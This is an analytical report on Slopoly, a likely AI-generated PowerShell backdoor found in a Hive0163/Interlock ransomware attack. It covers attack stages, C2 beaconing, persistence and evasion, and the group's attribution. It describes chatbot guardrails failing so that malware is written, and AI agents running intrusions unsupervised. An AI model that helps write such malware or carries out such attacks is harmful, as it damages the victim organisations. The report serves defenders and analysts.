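# Slopoly: the likely AI-generated malware IBM X-Force found in a Hive0163 ransomware attack

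## Background: how ransomware attacks work and where AI enters

Slopoly is malware that IBM's threat intelligence team, X-Force, found on a server during a ransomware attack in early 2026 and made public that March. It is a backdoor, a program that lets an attacker keep running commands on a compromised computer. X-Force tracks the attackers as Hive0163, a group that steals data, extorts money and deploys a ransomware family named Interlock. In IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks*, X-Force claimed that Slopoly was probably written by a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can write prose and code on request. X-Force also claimed that AI now lets criminals build new malware in a fraction of the time it used to take.

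These claims need different evidence. A script can contain clues about who or what wrote it, but few about how long it took to write. X-Force gave no figure for the time saved.

### The stages of a ransomware attack

Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Encryption comes near the end of an attack. Attackers may first spend days or weeks inside the network, and they use most of their tools during that time. *#StopRansomware* (2025), a joint advisory by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and two partner bodies, describes this sequence for Interlock attacks, drawing on FBI investigations up to June 2025.

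An attack starts with initial access, a foothold on one machine. Interlock's operators often get it through legitimate websites they have tampered with, where visitors see a prompt to update Chrome or Edge and download malware instead. The FBI also saw them use ClickFix, a trick in which a fake "prove you are human" page quietly copies a malicious command to the user's clipboard, then tells the user to open the Windows Run box, paste and press Enter. Because the user runs the command, the attacker doesn't need a software flaw. The Slopoly intrusion began with ClickFix. Some attackers instead buy access from an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the access. Hive0163 reportedly breaks into some networks itself and buys access to others.

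One pasted command gives the attacker only brief control, so it usually downloads a backdoor. The backdoor sends messages called beacons at intervals to the attacker's command-and-control (C2) servers, which send orders to infected machines. A beacon reports in or asks for orders. A C2 framework has a client on the victim's machine and a server side, and the script that X-Force found appears to be the client for such a framework. The backdoor also needs persistence, a way to restart after a reboot or logout. Interlock's operators have done this by putting a file in the Windows Startup folder or adding an entry called "Chrome Updater" to the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings.

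Other tools support the backdoor. A builder produces ready-to-use copies of a malware client with chosen or random settings. A loader unpacks and starts other malware, and a crypter disguises malware to evade scanners. Attackers tend to run several backdoors at once so that they keep access if a defender finds one. Hive0163 already had two others running when it installed Slopoly.

The first machine seldom holds enough to justify a large ransom, so the attackers explore the network. In the Interlock cases, a script ran a few ordinary Windows commands to list the current user, the running services, the drives and the neighbouring computers. The operators then installed a program that collects saved logins and another that records keystrokes. With working passwords, they could move to other machines through Remote Desktop, which IT staff also use for support. In some cases they took over domain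 administrator accounts, which have administrator rights across a whole Windows network.

Interlock's operators then copied the data out. The FBI saw them browse victims' cloud storage with Microsoft's Azure Storage Explorer and move files with WinSCP, a free file-transfer program. Neither is malware, and CISA warns against treating the presence of such tools as proof of an attack.

Interlock uses two ciphers. It generates a new key for each file and encrypts the file with AES, a fast method that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. It then encrypts that key with RSA, which uses a public key to encrypt and a separate private key to decrypt, and normally attaches the encrypted key to the file. The victim therefore has every file key but can't use them without the private key, which only the attackers have.

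The ransom note gives the victim a code and an address on Tor, a network that hides a site's location, but no price. The operators state their demand once the victim makes contact. They steal data before encrypting it, then withhold the key and threaten to publish the data, a tactic called double extortion. A victim with good backups can restore the encrypted data but still faces the threat of publication. Some criminals have stopped encrypting data and extort victims with the stolen data alone, according to CISA's *#StopRansomware Guide* (2023).

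Slopoly belongs to the backdoor stage of this sequence, and X-Force attributed no other tool in the attack to an AI. This limits what the case can show about speed. Writing a C2 client faster shortens the attackers' preparation, but not the theft or the encryption. IBM makes the broader claim that AI-generated malware cuts the time an operator needs both to develop an attack and to execute it. Faster development follows fairly naturally if an LLM did write the script, but the claim about faster execution needs a separate argument.

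### Who reports attacks, and in what words

Most public knowledge of ransomware groups comes from threat intelligence teams, which work out who is attacking, what tools they use, and how defenders can recognise them. X-Force is one of several such teams inside large technology and security companies. *IBM X-Force Threat Analysis*, by Frydrych-Dean, Fasulo and Henson, describes a typical case, in which X-Force led the response to a break-in in March 2025 and tied it to a month of campaigns that delivered a banking trojan to people in Mexico and Costa Rica. The three are a threat hunt researcher, a cyber threat researcher and a malware reverse engineer, who takes malicious programs apart to see what they do.

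Such teams also use telemetry (records that a security company's products send back from customers' machines) and files that people upload to shared scanning services. They publish lists of file fingerprints and server addresses so others can search for the same attackers. Their reports are also partly advertising. The Slopoly post ends by offering a 30-day trial of X-Force's paid intelligence service. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but outsiders can't fully check them because X-Force did not name the victim and released the script only in redacted form.

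Names like Hive0163 refer to clusters of incidents that share tools, servers and habits, because intelligence teams rarely know the people behind an attack. Each company sees different victims and draws the boundaries of a cluster differently. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, lists other companies' names beside each group, with the warning that the definitions may overlap only in part. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* gives Cozy Bear, APT29 and UNC2452 as other names for the espionage group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. In July 2026 the group gained another name, ICE RELIC, under the scheme in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026).

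Security companies have tried to match the different names they give the same attackers. CrowdStrike reported that it and Microsoft had reconciled their names for more than 80 adversaries. The two companies do not expect a universal standard, and Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* criticises the lack of a public, vendor-neutral naming system. X-Force's labels combine the word "Hive" with a number. The Hacker News reported that IBM uses Hive0133 for the criminals others call TA544, Bamboo Spider or Zeus Panda. Hive0163 is X-Force's name for attackers whom most other organisations call Interlock, after the ransomware. The two labels cover much of the same activity, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that they cover exactly the same people.

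The word "likely" has an official meaning for US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees those agencies, defines it as a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent. The directive separates likelihood from confidence, which concerns how good the basis for the judgement is. For example, someone who has examined a fair coin can give heads an even chance with high confidence, while someone guessing about a stranger's coin might give the same chance with hardly any confidence.

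Private companies have no duty to follow the directive, and even government analysts often don't. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, wrote that analysts use "likely" because it works better than a percentage, and that they seldom consult the official scale. X-Force's report has no scale of its own. X-Force calls Slopoly "likely" AI-generated and elsewhere writes that the analysis "strongly suggests" an LLM developed it, which sounds firmer. On the government scale, "likely" would leave a 20 to 45 percent chance that the judgement is wrong. X-Force may not have meant that range, but it gives some idea of how much doubt the word can express.

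Retellings quickly drop the doubt about whether AI generated Slopoly. The OECD's *AI-Generated Slopoly Malware Used in Hive0163 Ransomware Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents whose summary is itself labeled "AI generated", omits "likely". A caption in Nozomi Networks' *Artificial Intelligence in Modern Cybersecurity* also calls Slopoly AI-generated without qualification. Paganini (2026), in *AI-assisted Slopoly malware powers Hive0163's ransomware campaigns*, uses "AI-assisted", which is a weaker claim. X-Force itself drops the hedge within its opening paragraph, which first says "likely AI-generated" and then cites "AI-generated malware such as Slopoly" to show how easily criminals can use AI. Insofar as the claim about speed rests on Slopoly, it can be no more certain than the claim that AI generated the malware.

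### Where AI can enter an attack

"AI malware" covers several quite different things, and the differences decide what evidence an investigator can hope to find.

AI-generated malware is malware that was written entirely or mostly by an LLM but doesn't need one to run. For example, a criminal might ask a chatbot for a script that contacts a server every minute and runs any commands it receives. If the chatbot's guardrails (the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests) fail, it writes the script. The criminal can then fix bugs with the chatbot's help and install the script on a victim's computer, where it runs without the chatbot.

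AI-integrated malware calls an LLM while it runs. For example, a program on an accountant's laptop could carry an access key for a commercial AI service. It could send the service a list of folder names with a prompt to identify the ones that probably contain payroll records, then steal the folders listed in the response.

In an attack run by an AI agent, an LLM uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. A criminal might give the agent one stolen password for a chain of dental clinics and tell it to find the patient records. The agent would then scan the network, try the password on several machines, and write a new script when one fails, continuing without supervision.

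Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* uses a similar division, with the labels AI-generated, AI-augmented and AI-orchestrated, and treats it as a scale of autonomy. Its "augmented" category matches only loosely, because it includes live voice cloning and an attacker's AI-aided research, neither of which is malware. Attacks can also mix the types. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu reported in November 2026 on a ransomware operation in which a human ran some parts and an AI agent ran others.

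AI-integrated malware may carry prompts or access keys in its file, and it produces traffic to an AI service that a defender can watch for. The AI provider may have records of an agent's work. AI-generated malware may leave no such evidence, because the AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes", according to Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). X-Force had the Slopoly script but no record of how it was made, so it had to judge from the code whether AI had written it.

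*AI Malware*, by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, gives a finer classification. It defines AI malware as software whose core development or behaviour while running depends on generative AI, and names five types. It explains only "embedded" in any detail, so the other descriptions below give the plain sense of the names.

| Type | What the LLM does | Nearest category above |
|---|---|---|
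| LLM-translated | Converts existing malware into another programming language | AI-generated |
| LLM-generated | Writes the malware's code | AI-generated |
| LLM-deployed | Delivers or installs the malware on a target | Attack run by an AI agent |
| LLM-driven | Chooses commands or actions while the malware runs | AI-integrated |
| LLM-embedded | Does the same from a model that the malware carries with it | AI-integrated |

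Recorded Future knew of no confirmed LLM-embedded malware in real attacks. X-Force's account of Slopoly fits the label "LLM-generated". IBM files the case under "AI-driven malware development", meaning that people develop malware with AI's help. This is easy to confuse with LLM-driven malware, which queries a model on the victim's machine, but X-Force described nothing like that in Slopoly. "LLM-translated" malware would require an older original. Hive0163 has backdoors in several programming languages, but X-Force called Slopoly's framework novel and identified no source for it.

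Recorded Future also grades cases by maturity, from Level 1 (experimenting) to Level 5 (campaigns that AI runs from end to end with no human oversight). Slopoly is not among its examples but would presumably fall under Level 2, which covers attackers who use AI for familiar tasks such as writing code. The Level 2 examples include a C2 framework that a state-sponsored group developed with Google's Gemini. Neither the types nor the levels specify how much of the code an LLM must write for it to count as "generated". A script written entirely by an LLM could look much like one that a criminal wrote by hand and then had an LLM tidy and comment.

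## The case report: the attack and what Slopoly did

X-Force published its account of the attack on 12 March 2026, according to IT Brew. Nearly everything known about the intrusion comes from that account, which describes one attack on an unnamed victim. X-Force gave the rough order in which the attackers brought in their tools, but no dates. The only duration it gave was for Slopoly, which the attackers used to keep access to a server for more than a week.

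### From a pasted command to encryption

The attack began when a ClickFix page tricked someone into running a command in PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows. The command installed NodeSnake, a JavaScript backdoor used mainly to download other malware. Its operator can make it download and start a Windows program, a code library or more JavaScript. NodeSnake can also run a single command and return the result, set itself to restart, update itself, and change how often it contacts its server.

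InterlockRAT, a more capable JavaScript backdoor, followed NodeSnake ("RAT" stands for remote access trojan). It communicates over a web socket, a connection that stays open so that either end can send data at any time. IBM highlights two of its functions, a reverse shell and a SOCKS5 tunnel. The reverse shell makes the infected machine connect out to the attackers and give them a live command line. Firewalls tend to restrict incoming connections more than outgoing ones, so this often works where connecting to the machine from outside would fail. The SOCKS5 tunnel relays the attackers' traffic through the infected machine, so that the traffic appears to other computers on the network to come from that machine.

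These functions suit the long middle part of a ransomware attack. IBM X-Force's later study, *Interlock and Rhysida within the ransomware ecosystem*, describes attackers starting Remote Desktop sessions through InterlockRAT's reverse shell, which made the logins look local. X-Force did not link that observation to this victim.

Hive0163 then used the backdoor to install Slopoly and two legitimate tools. Advanced IP Scanner lists the devices on a network, which helps an attacker decide where to go next. AzCopy is Microsoft's command-line program for copying files to and from its Azure cloud storage. Both are common in ransomware cases. In *Ransomware Under Pressure*, Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ransomware incidents that Google's response team, Mandiant, handled in 2025. They found network scanners of this kind in about half of the intrusions, and several cases in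 which attackers used AzCopy to move stolen files to Azure storage they controlled. CISA had already listed AzCopy among the tools the Interlock group used to steal data.

The attackers deployed the Interlock ransomware last, packed inside a loader that X-Force calls JunkFiction. The loader stores the ransomware in encrypted, compressed form, so scanning the file doesn't reveal the ransomware itself. When the loader runs, it decrypts and unpacks the ransomware, then copies it over the loader's own code in memory. This would normally crash a program, but JunkFiction's working code sits after a block of useless functions larger than the ransomware, so the copying overwrites only those functions. The loader also breaks its working code into small pieces with junk between them, which slows down anyone trying to analyze it.

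Interlock can encrypt files on every drive on the machine. It encrypts the system drive last and skips the folders Windows needs. If another program has a file open, Interlock can stop that program to encrypt the file. It leaves a ransom note in each folder where it has encrypted something. X-Force did not say how many machines Interlock encrypted in this attack.

The attackers had a tool other than Slopoly for every stage in this sequence. NodeSnake and InterlockRAT gave them control, the scanner mapped the network, AzCopy could move the data, and Interlock encrypted the files. Slopoly gave them another way to run commands on a server they could already reach.

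### What the script did

Slopoly is a PowerShell script. X-Force thinks a builder probably produced it because it contains a timestamp and fixed values that a builder would fill in for each new copy: a session number, the C2 server's address, the beacon intervals and the name of a mutex (a lock that programs commonly use to stop a second copy from starting). But a person could also type these values in by hand, and X-Force never recovered a builder. Even so, the next sentence of IBM's report treats the builder's existence as a fact and says the builder put Slopoly on the server.

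The script sat in a folder whose path looks like part of Windows. For persistence, it used a scheduled task, which makes Windows start a program at a set time or after a set event. The task was named "Runtime Broker" after a genuine Windows process, so an administrator skimming the task list might well have overlooked it. Ransomware groups routinely use scheduled tasks. Sadayappan and colleagues describe a case involving another ransomware family, Rhysida, in which a task restarted the attackers' tunnelling tool every 12 hours.

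When Slopoly starts, it looks up the machine's public internet address, the machine's name, the username, and whether the script has administrator rights. It sends this information to the C2 server in a beacon called a heartbeat, which repeats every 30 seconds. Every 50 seconds, it also checks the server for a command. If there is one, Slopoly runs it through the Windows command prompt and sends back the output.

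Slopoly also keeps a detailed log file, which rolls over when it reaches 1 MB. Programs usually do this by setting the full file aside and starting a new one. The log would help someone who was still getting the script to work, though it could also help investigators.

The script's location may explain why X-Force was able to examine it. Slopoly's folder is inside ProgramData, a Windows directory that Interlock skips when it searches a drive for files to encrypt. Interlock also skips ordinary PowerShell script files. X-Force did not make this connection, but the descriptions of Slopoly and Interlock imply that the ransomware, running with its usual settings, would have left the backdoor readable.

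### The traffic it produced

Slopoly would send 20,160 heartbeats in a week at one every 30 seconds, and request commands 12,096 times at one request every 50 seconds. That makes 32,256 messages, or about 4,600 a day. X-Force published no traffic counts, so these figures are calculated from the intervals alone. Restarts and slow commands would lower them, but the attackers had access for somewhat longer than a week, which would raise the total.

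Slopoly's traffic can stand out even if nobody reads the messages. A defender can list the connections between one machine and one outside address and measure the gaps between them. Someone browsing the web produces bursts of connections, then long silences, and usually nothing overnight. Slopoly's heartbeats would produce gaps of almost exactly 30 seconds, day and night. The pattern should be easier to see on a server than on a laptop, because people seldom browse the web from servers.

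Update checkers and monitoring software also run on timers, and a large network may have thousands of them, so regular timing doesn't prove that a program is malicious. The analyst still has to find out why this server contacts this unfamiliar domain so often. X-Force did not say whether anyone at the victim organization noticed the traffic, but the attackers had access for a week, which suggests that nobody acted on it in time.

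The script contained a function named "Jitter" that it never used. Jitter is random variation in the delay between beacons. For example, the script could have waited anywhere from 20 to 40 seconds between heartbeats instead of exactly 30, which would have made it harder to find by searching for even gaps. But the average would still have been 30 seconds, so the script would still have sent about 20,160 heartbeats a week to the same place. A longer interval would have reduced that number. One heartbeat an hour comes to 168 a week.

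X-Force did not publish the function, so the purpose given here is inferred from its name. People who deploy Interlock had used the technique before. In one 2025 Interlock case, Sadayappan and colleagues found a reconnaissance script that did pause for random periods between commands, probably to avoid setting off an alarm by running them in quick succession. Whoever prepared Slopoly either didn't notice that the function was unused or left it in anyway. X-Force counts the unused function among the signs that AI wrote Slopoly.

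If Slopoly recorded every message, its 1 MB log would have had room for about 31 bytes for each of the week's 32,256 messages. A date and time alone usually take 19 bytes, so the log would have filled up before the end of the week. IBM reports that X-Force could not recover any of the commands run on the machine, but does not explain whether the log survived or whether the script ever wrote commands to it.

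### Why X-Force called it mediocre

X-Force called the Slopoly script "mediocre at best" from a technical standpoint, but also a fully functional backdoor. It ran commands and returned the results, as a backdoor must, but had no more advanced features. The two backdoors already on the network did the same job with more options.

| | NodeSnake | InterlockRAT | Slopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language in this attack | JavaScript | JavaScript | PowerShell |
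| Contact with its server | Separate web requests | An open web socket | Separate web requests |
| Where it can find a server | A list of domains and IP addresses | A list of domains and IP addresses | One address set in the script |
| Runs a command and returns the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator can change the beacon interval | Yes | Yes | No such function reported |
| Live command line | No | Yes | No such function reported |
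| Relays the attackers' other traffic | No | Yes | No such function reported |
| Updates itself | Yes | Yes | No such function reported |
| Deletes itself | No | Yes | No such function reported |

An operator using InterlockRAT's live command line sees the answer to a command almost at once, while a command sent through Slopoly waits for the malware's next request, which takes 25 seconds on average and up to 50. If each command depends on the answer to the one before, ten commands could involve more than eight minutes of waiting.

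Slopoly was also easier to cut off from its server because it had only one server address, so blocking that domain could have made it useless. NodeSnake and InterlockRAT carry lists of server addresses and can try another if a defender blocks one. Many of those addresses are on a Cloudflare service that gives a machine a public web address while hiding its real location.

Slopoly could still do harm. Agnes Ramos-Beauchamp, a malware reverse engineer at X-Force, told IT Brew that even a simple PowerShell backdoor can let an attacker steal data, download more malware and move across a network. Slopoly would run any command its server sent, within the permissions of the account it ran under, so an operator could have made up for many of its missing functions by ordering it to download another tool.

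Comments in Slopoly's code describe it as a "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client". Polymorphic malware changes its own code so that its copies look different, which defeats scanners that search for a known file. X-Force wrote that Slopoly "can hardly be considered polymorphic" because it can't modify its own code while it runs.

The builder, if there was one, may have given each copy different settings and function names. Two victims would then have had files with different fingerprints, and a scanner looking for the first file would have missed the second. X-Force considers such variation standard practice among malware builders, but it had only one copy, so it could not check whether copies varied.

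Hive0163 had little need for polymorphic code to get this benefit. AWS's *Amazon threat intelligence teams identify Interlock ransomware campaign targeting enterprise firewalls* describes a badly secured server where the group stored its tools. The attackers had altered most of their scripts and programs for each target, so tools that worked identically had different fingerprints. Amazon left most file fingerprints out of its published list for that reason. Slopoly itself seems hardly polymorphic, because the useful property its label describes would have come from the builder rather than the script.

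### Was it a live trial?

Hive0163 already had two better backdoors when it installed Slopoly, and X-Force thinks the group was probably trying it out. IBM's report compares the deployment to a live-fire exercise, military training with real ammunition, because the attackers had several other backdoors in use and installed Slopoly late in the attack. A group testing new software would want a victim it already controlled, so that a failure would do little harm to the attack.

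Slopoly may instead have been a spare backdoor, which would explain both observations about equally well. Amazon's analysts found the commercial remote-desktop program ScreenConnect alongside Interlock's own malware and described the combination as "buying insurance". Amazon also reported that the group had built the same backdoor in JavaScript and Java, so that it could keep its access if defenders detected one version. A group adding a spare already has other backdoors, and may well add it late, when it has more to lose.

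Slopoly had some advantages as a backup. NodeSnake and InterlockRAT share code, and IBM X-Force has seen them contact the same servers, so a defender who found one and searched the network for its server addresses could easily find the other. That search would have missed Slopoly, which was written in a different language and used a different server. No security company had yet published a description of Slopoly.

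On the other hand, the group had better backup tools. ScreenConnect is a legitimate product whose traffic looks like ordinary IT support, and the group also had Supper, a backdoor that works much like InterlockRAT. An operator who cared only about keeping access would have had little reason to prefer an untried script that contacted its server 4,600 times a day. This is probably the best argument that the group was testing Slopoly, and it depends more on the group's other tools than on when it installed Slopoly. The detailed log and unused Jitter function also fit unfinished software, but an LLM could just as well have added them unasked.

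Both explanations could be true, since an operator could install a new script as a spare and watch how it performed. Another possibility is that one operator simply liked using their own tool, as X-Force describes Hive0163 as several shifting subgroups.

Later reports have so far not shown whether the group kept using Slopoly. SOC Prime's *Interlock and Rhysida* (2026), dated 16 June, summarises the longer X-Force study. That study's one line about this attack mentions NodeSnake, InterlockRAT and the ransomware but not Slopoly, which is also missing from its list of notable tools from the group's servers. Health-ISAC's *Threat Actor Profile* (2026), published in August for hospitals and other health organisations, does not include Slopoly among the group's common tools either.

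That would fit a trial that led nowhere, but the evidence is weak because X-Force calls its list of tools non-exhaustive and Health-ISAC includes an unspecified entry for "PowerShell backdoors". A group that can easily have a new script written might also replace Slopoly with something nobody would recognise as its successor. A live trial is still a reasonable guess, perhaps the best available, but the two reasons X-Force gives don't quite justify its "likely".

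The commands would have been much better evidence. A few harmless commands, such as listing a folder or printing the user's name, would suggest that the attackers were testing the script, while a long series that searched for backups or copied files would show that they relied on it.

### What remains unknown

Because the commands are missing, nobody outside the group can say what the attackers did with Slopoly during the week, or whether they did anything with it. Slopoly would have sent thousands of heartbeats and requests even if the server never replied with a command.

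X-Force did not identify the victim, its industry or its country. It did not say how much data the attackers took, what ransom they demanded or whether anyone paid. It could not determine which model wrote the script, though it thought the script's quality suggested a less advanced one.

X-Force also had only Slopoly's client script, not its builder or server software, so its judgement about AI authorship rests on that script alone. X-Force reproduced a picture, captured by a user on X, of a login panel on Slopoly's server, which shows that server software existed. IBM cites Slopoly as an example of how quickly criminals can now develop malware "frameworks", but an LLM may have written all three parts or only the client for a panel that somebody already had.

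It is also unknown whether Slopoly changed the outcome, but the attackers could most likely have achieved the same result without it. The script would probably have mattered only if they had lost their other backdoors for a time or used it for something they could not conveniently do with InterlockRAT, and X-Force reported neither.

### What the retellings added

Several summaries fill these gaps with details that X-Force did not report, most commonly that Slopoly stole data. OECD's incident entry says the malware enabled "persistent unauthorized access and data theft". SC Media's *AI-generated malware Slopoly used in Interlock ransomware attacks*, a brief based on a Bleeping Computer article, describes the week of access as "facilitating significant data exfiltration". Lifeboat Foundation's *AI-generated Slopoly malware used in Interlock ransomware attack* says Slopoly allowed the attacker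 to stay on the server and steal data.

X-Force wrote that the group's main objective is extortion through data theft, that the attackers brought in AzCopy, and that Slopoly kept them on a server for over a week. These facts suggest that the attackers stole data. Sadayappan and colleagues found confirmed or suspected theft in about 77 percent of the ransomware intrusions they reviewed, and the presence of AzCopy makes theft more likely still. But InterlockRAT's operators brought in AzCopy, and no published evidence connects Slopoly to the copying of any files. Slopoly could have started a transfer, but X-Force has no record that it did.

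Tech Jacks Solutions, a cybersecurity news site, published two conflicting accounts of the timing. In one, the attackers had access for more than a week before they began taking data. In the other, they took data for more than a week before anyone detected them. X-Force gave no date for any theft, so neither account has support. The second also lists confirmed victims in healthcare, education and the public sector. Interlock has attacked organisations in all three sectors, but X-Force did not place this victim in any of them.

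Other changes are smaller. Paganini writes that the attackers used Slopoly, AzCopy and the scanner to "expand access and move laterally", but X-Force did not give that purpose for Slopoly. Several accounts, including the OECD's, refer to "attacks", although there was only one. Hive Pro's *AI-Assisted Slopoly Backdoor Powers Interlock Ransomware Intrusion* calls the backdoor "a significant evolution in ransomware attack methodologies", whereas X-Force had called it unspectacular. The Hacker News (2026) was more careful, describing one attack and noting that the commands run on the network were unknown.

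The mistake about data theft matters most in practice in the OECD's database, which separates incidents, where an AI system has led to harm, from hazards. The OECD classifies the case as an incident on the grounds that the use of AI directly led to financial extortion, data theft and persistent unauthorised access. X-Force's evidence connects Slopoly only with the access, and the attackers already had two other backdoors on that network.

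## Investigations of the group: who Hive0163 is

Hive0163 had been extorting organisations for more than a year when it installed Slopoly. Investigators from the FBI, Amazon, Cisco and IBM have analysed its tools and some of its servers, but they identify no members in their reports. Most of what they report about the people behind the attacks comes from working out who else uses the same tools.

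### Several teams with shared tools

In March 2026, IBM X-Force described Hive0163 as several "dynamic subclusters", or shifting sets of attackers, with access to the same private crypters, backdoors and ransomware. X-Force thinks members of the group wrote at least some of these tools.

Private crypters are some of the best evidence of which cybercriminals work together. A crypter only works while security products fail to recognise it, so its developer has to keep changing it and has good reason to sell it to few people. If two pieces of malware use the same private crypter, the people behind them probably at least share a supplier. This reasoning fails if someone leaks the crypter or sells it widely. IBM X-Force has medium to high confidence that the malware families around Hive0163 each have a fairly small number of users.

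X-Force developed this approach on ITG23, a criminal group also known as Wizard Spider or the Trickbot Group. According to IBM X-Force, ITG23 became known for Trickbot, a banking trojan from 2016, and later developed the Conti and Diavol ransomware. In *ITG23 crypters highlight cooperation between cyber criminal groups*, Hammond, Villadsen and Mühr (2022) combined an analysis of the group's crypters with its leaked internal chats to find out which other criminals it worked with. Mühr later wrote the Slopoly report. After Conti shut down, X-Force looked for the same crypters in newer attacks for *Despite Conti shutdown, operators remain active and collaborative in new factions*. Duo's *Conti and Trickbot Crypters Bring Clarity to Complex Threat Landscape* reports that the former members had split into several groups that still talked to each other and shared infrastructure.

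X-Force lists former ITG23 crypter developers among Hive0163's suspected contacts, but the evidence it published in June 2026 points more towards other groups. Dave, an ITG23 crypter, still appears on new malware, including some copies of the Supper backdoor. Hive0163 and the attackers behind the Rhysida ransomware both use Supper, but X-Force connects the copies protected by Dave with the Rhysida attackers and the operators of the IceNova backdoor. Hive0163 prefers a different crypter, JunkFiction. Its connection to ITG23 may therefore be little more than the use of a backdoor that some former ITG23 associates also use.

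The other suspected ties vary a good deal in strength.

| Name | What it is | Evidence of a tie to Hive0163 |
|---|---|---|
| Rhysida | Ransomware that its developers rent to other criminals | Similar code and methods; attackers on both sides use Supper |
| Supper | Backdoor | Copies on servers that Hive0163 probably ran; close relation to InterlockRAT |
| Broomstick, also called Oyster | Backdoor common in Rhysida attacks | Mostly indirect, through Supper and a shared means of reaching victims |
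| SystemBC | Malware that relays attackers' traffic | Three copies on the same servers; the FBI also saw it in Interlock attacks |
| TA569 | Initial access broker that uses SocGholish malware | Another company's report of one intrusion in January 2025 |
| TAG-124 | System that steers visitors of hacked websites to malware | Several infections from September 2024 onwards, and similar code |

Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence team of the network equipment maker Cisco, first suggested, with low confidence, that Interlock came out of Rhysida. Talos found that the two ransomware programs skip similar lists of folders and file types. Both groups had named their ransomware file conhost.exe, after a genuine Windows program, and both used AzCopy to steal data. In their ransom notes, both groups posed as a helpful partner who had noticed a security problem. Any of these similarities could be imitation,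 since a criminal can copy a list or a ransom note from a published report.

X-Force later found similarities that are harder to explain that way. Supper and the Interlock ransomware have contained the same small component for deleting themselves, and some of Supper's commands carry a second number that matches the equivalent command in InterlockRAT. The earliest copies of Supper, from July 2024, were already inside the JunkFiction crypter, two months before anyone saw an Interlock attack. At least some of the people behind these tools were probably working together before that attack. X-Force concludes that Interlock and Rhysida have some relationship or common descent, but it doesn't know what kind.

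TAG-124, a traffic distribution system, may be more than a supplier. It uses code on hacked websites to check each visitor's browser details and send suitable visitors to a fake update or a ClickFix page. In January 2026 the security company Huntress described ModeloRAT, a backdoor that reached victims through this system. X-Force compared ModeloRAT with NodeSnake and found largely the same commands. Both programs also check each decrypted message for the same four bytes, which two programmers would be unlikely to choose independently. The developers of one may have had the other's code, though that alone doesn't show that they belong to the same group.

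### Why Hive0163 and Interlock don't fully match

Hive0163 is a name for the attackers rather than their ransomware, so Hive0163 activity can occur without an Interlock ransomware attack. If the group broke into a hospital with NodeSnake but staff removed the intruders before they encrypted anything, X-Force could count this as Hive0163 activity, but a count of Interlock ransomware attacks would miss it. The same would happen if one of the subclusters deployed somebody else's ransomware. IBM allowed for this in March 2026, when it wrote that the ransomware that follows these backdoors "may not be limited to Interlock only".

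By June, X-Force was writing "Hive0163, aka the Interlock ransomware group", as if the two were the same. It gave no reason for the change, which may only be shorthand. Sophos' *Interlock ransomware gang creates volatile situation* calls the group GOLD EMBRACE.

Published file fingerprints allow a partial check on how far the labels overlap. In July 2025, CISA and its partners drew on FBI investigations to list files that Interlock's operators had used. One has the same fingerprint as a copy of Supper that IBM X-Force links to Hive0163, so for that file at least, the FBI and X-Force were describing the same attackers. Amazon and X-Force also found identical copies of Certify, a tool for finding weaknesses in how a Windows network issues digital certificates. This match is weaker evidence because Certify is open source, and two unrelated groups could have downloaded the same copy.

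### Attacks since September 2024

The first Interlock attacks became known in September 2024. According to Health-ISAC, the group was then working on a small scale and used a basic PowerShell backdoor to steal passwords. Forescout, a security company, divides the group's first year into three phases and dates its "operational maturity" from February 2025. That month, the group also began to disguise its malware as software for connecting to an office network from home, such as FortiClient.

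Cisco Talos investigated one of the early attacks. An employee visited a legitimate news website that the attackers had tampered with, and downloaded a fake Chrome update. The attackers spent about 17 days in the network before they deployed the ransomware. In that time they stole passwords, moved between machines with Remote Desktop and copied data to their own Azure storage. The security software had stopped working on some servers, and Talos suspected that the attackers had either uninstalled it or used a vulnerable driver to disable it. In the ransom note, the attackers threatened to publish the data and alert the press if the victim didn't respond within 96 hours.

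The stages are much the same as in the Slopoly attack more than a year later, but with different malware at several of them.

In their advisory of 22 July 2025, CISA, the FBI and their partners described the group as opportunistic, choosing victims in North America and Europe that it could get into rather than targeting particular industries. In the attacks the FBI had seen, the ransomware encrypted virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine, but not workstations or physical servers. A company may run dozens of its servers this way, so encrypting them can stop most of its work. The attackers take payment in Bitcoin. Their ransom note names no sum, so they can set a price once they know who has replied. By the time of the advisory, they had published data from victims who didn't pay.

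In the same month, Health-ISAC counted 51 Interlock attacks since the group appeared, 7 of them on health organisations.

#### St. Paul

The attack on St. Paul, the capital of Minnesota, began on 25 July 2025, three days after the advisory. It cut off the internet in the city's libraries and recreation centres and stopped online payment of water and sewer bills, according to Star Tribune's *St. Paul doesn’t pay ransom for cyberattack*. Emergency calls still worked, but the mayor declared a state of emergency and the governor sent in the National Guard. More than two weeks later the city was still offline and preparing to reset the passwords of all 3,500 employees, according to MPR News' *St. Paul continues to grapple with ransomware attack* (2025).

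St. Paul refused to pay. In a presentation to a state hearing in August, the City of Saint Paul (2025) said that it made regular backups. Even so, it had restored only 75 percent of its systems by 22 October, almost three months after the attack, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout* (2025). Interlock claimed to have taken 43 gigabytes of the city's data and posted it online.

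In August the city expected the attack to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. By March 2026 the immediate response had cost $2.5 million, not counting longer-term improvements to the city's defences, according to Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026). The state approved $1.2 million in disaster aid, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul cyberattack*.

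At the August hearing, the city listed attribution among the subjects it could not discuss in public, so the public evidence against Interlock is mostly the group's own claim and the data it posted. Officials also would not say how the attackers got in, and nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the attack used ClickFix or the backdoors that X-Force later found alongside Slopoly.

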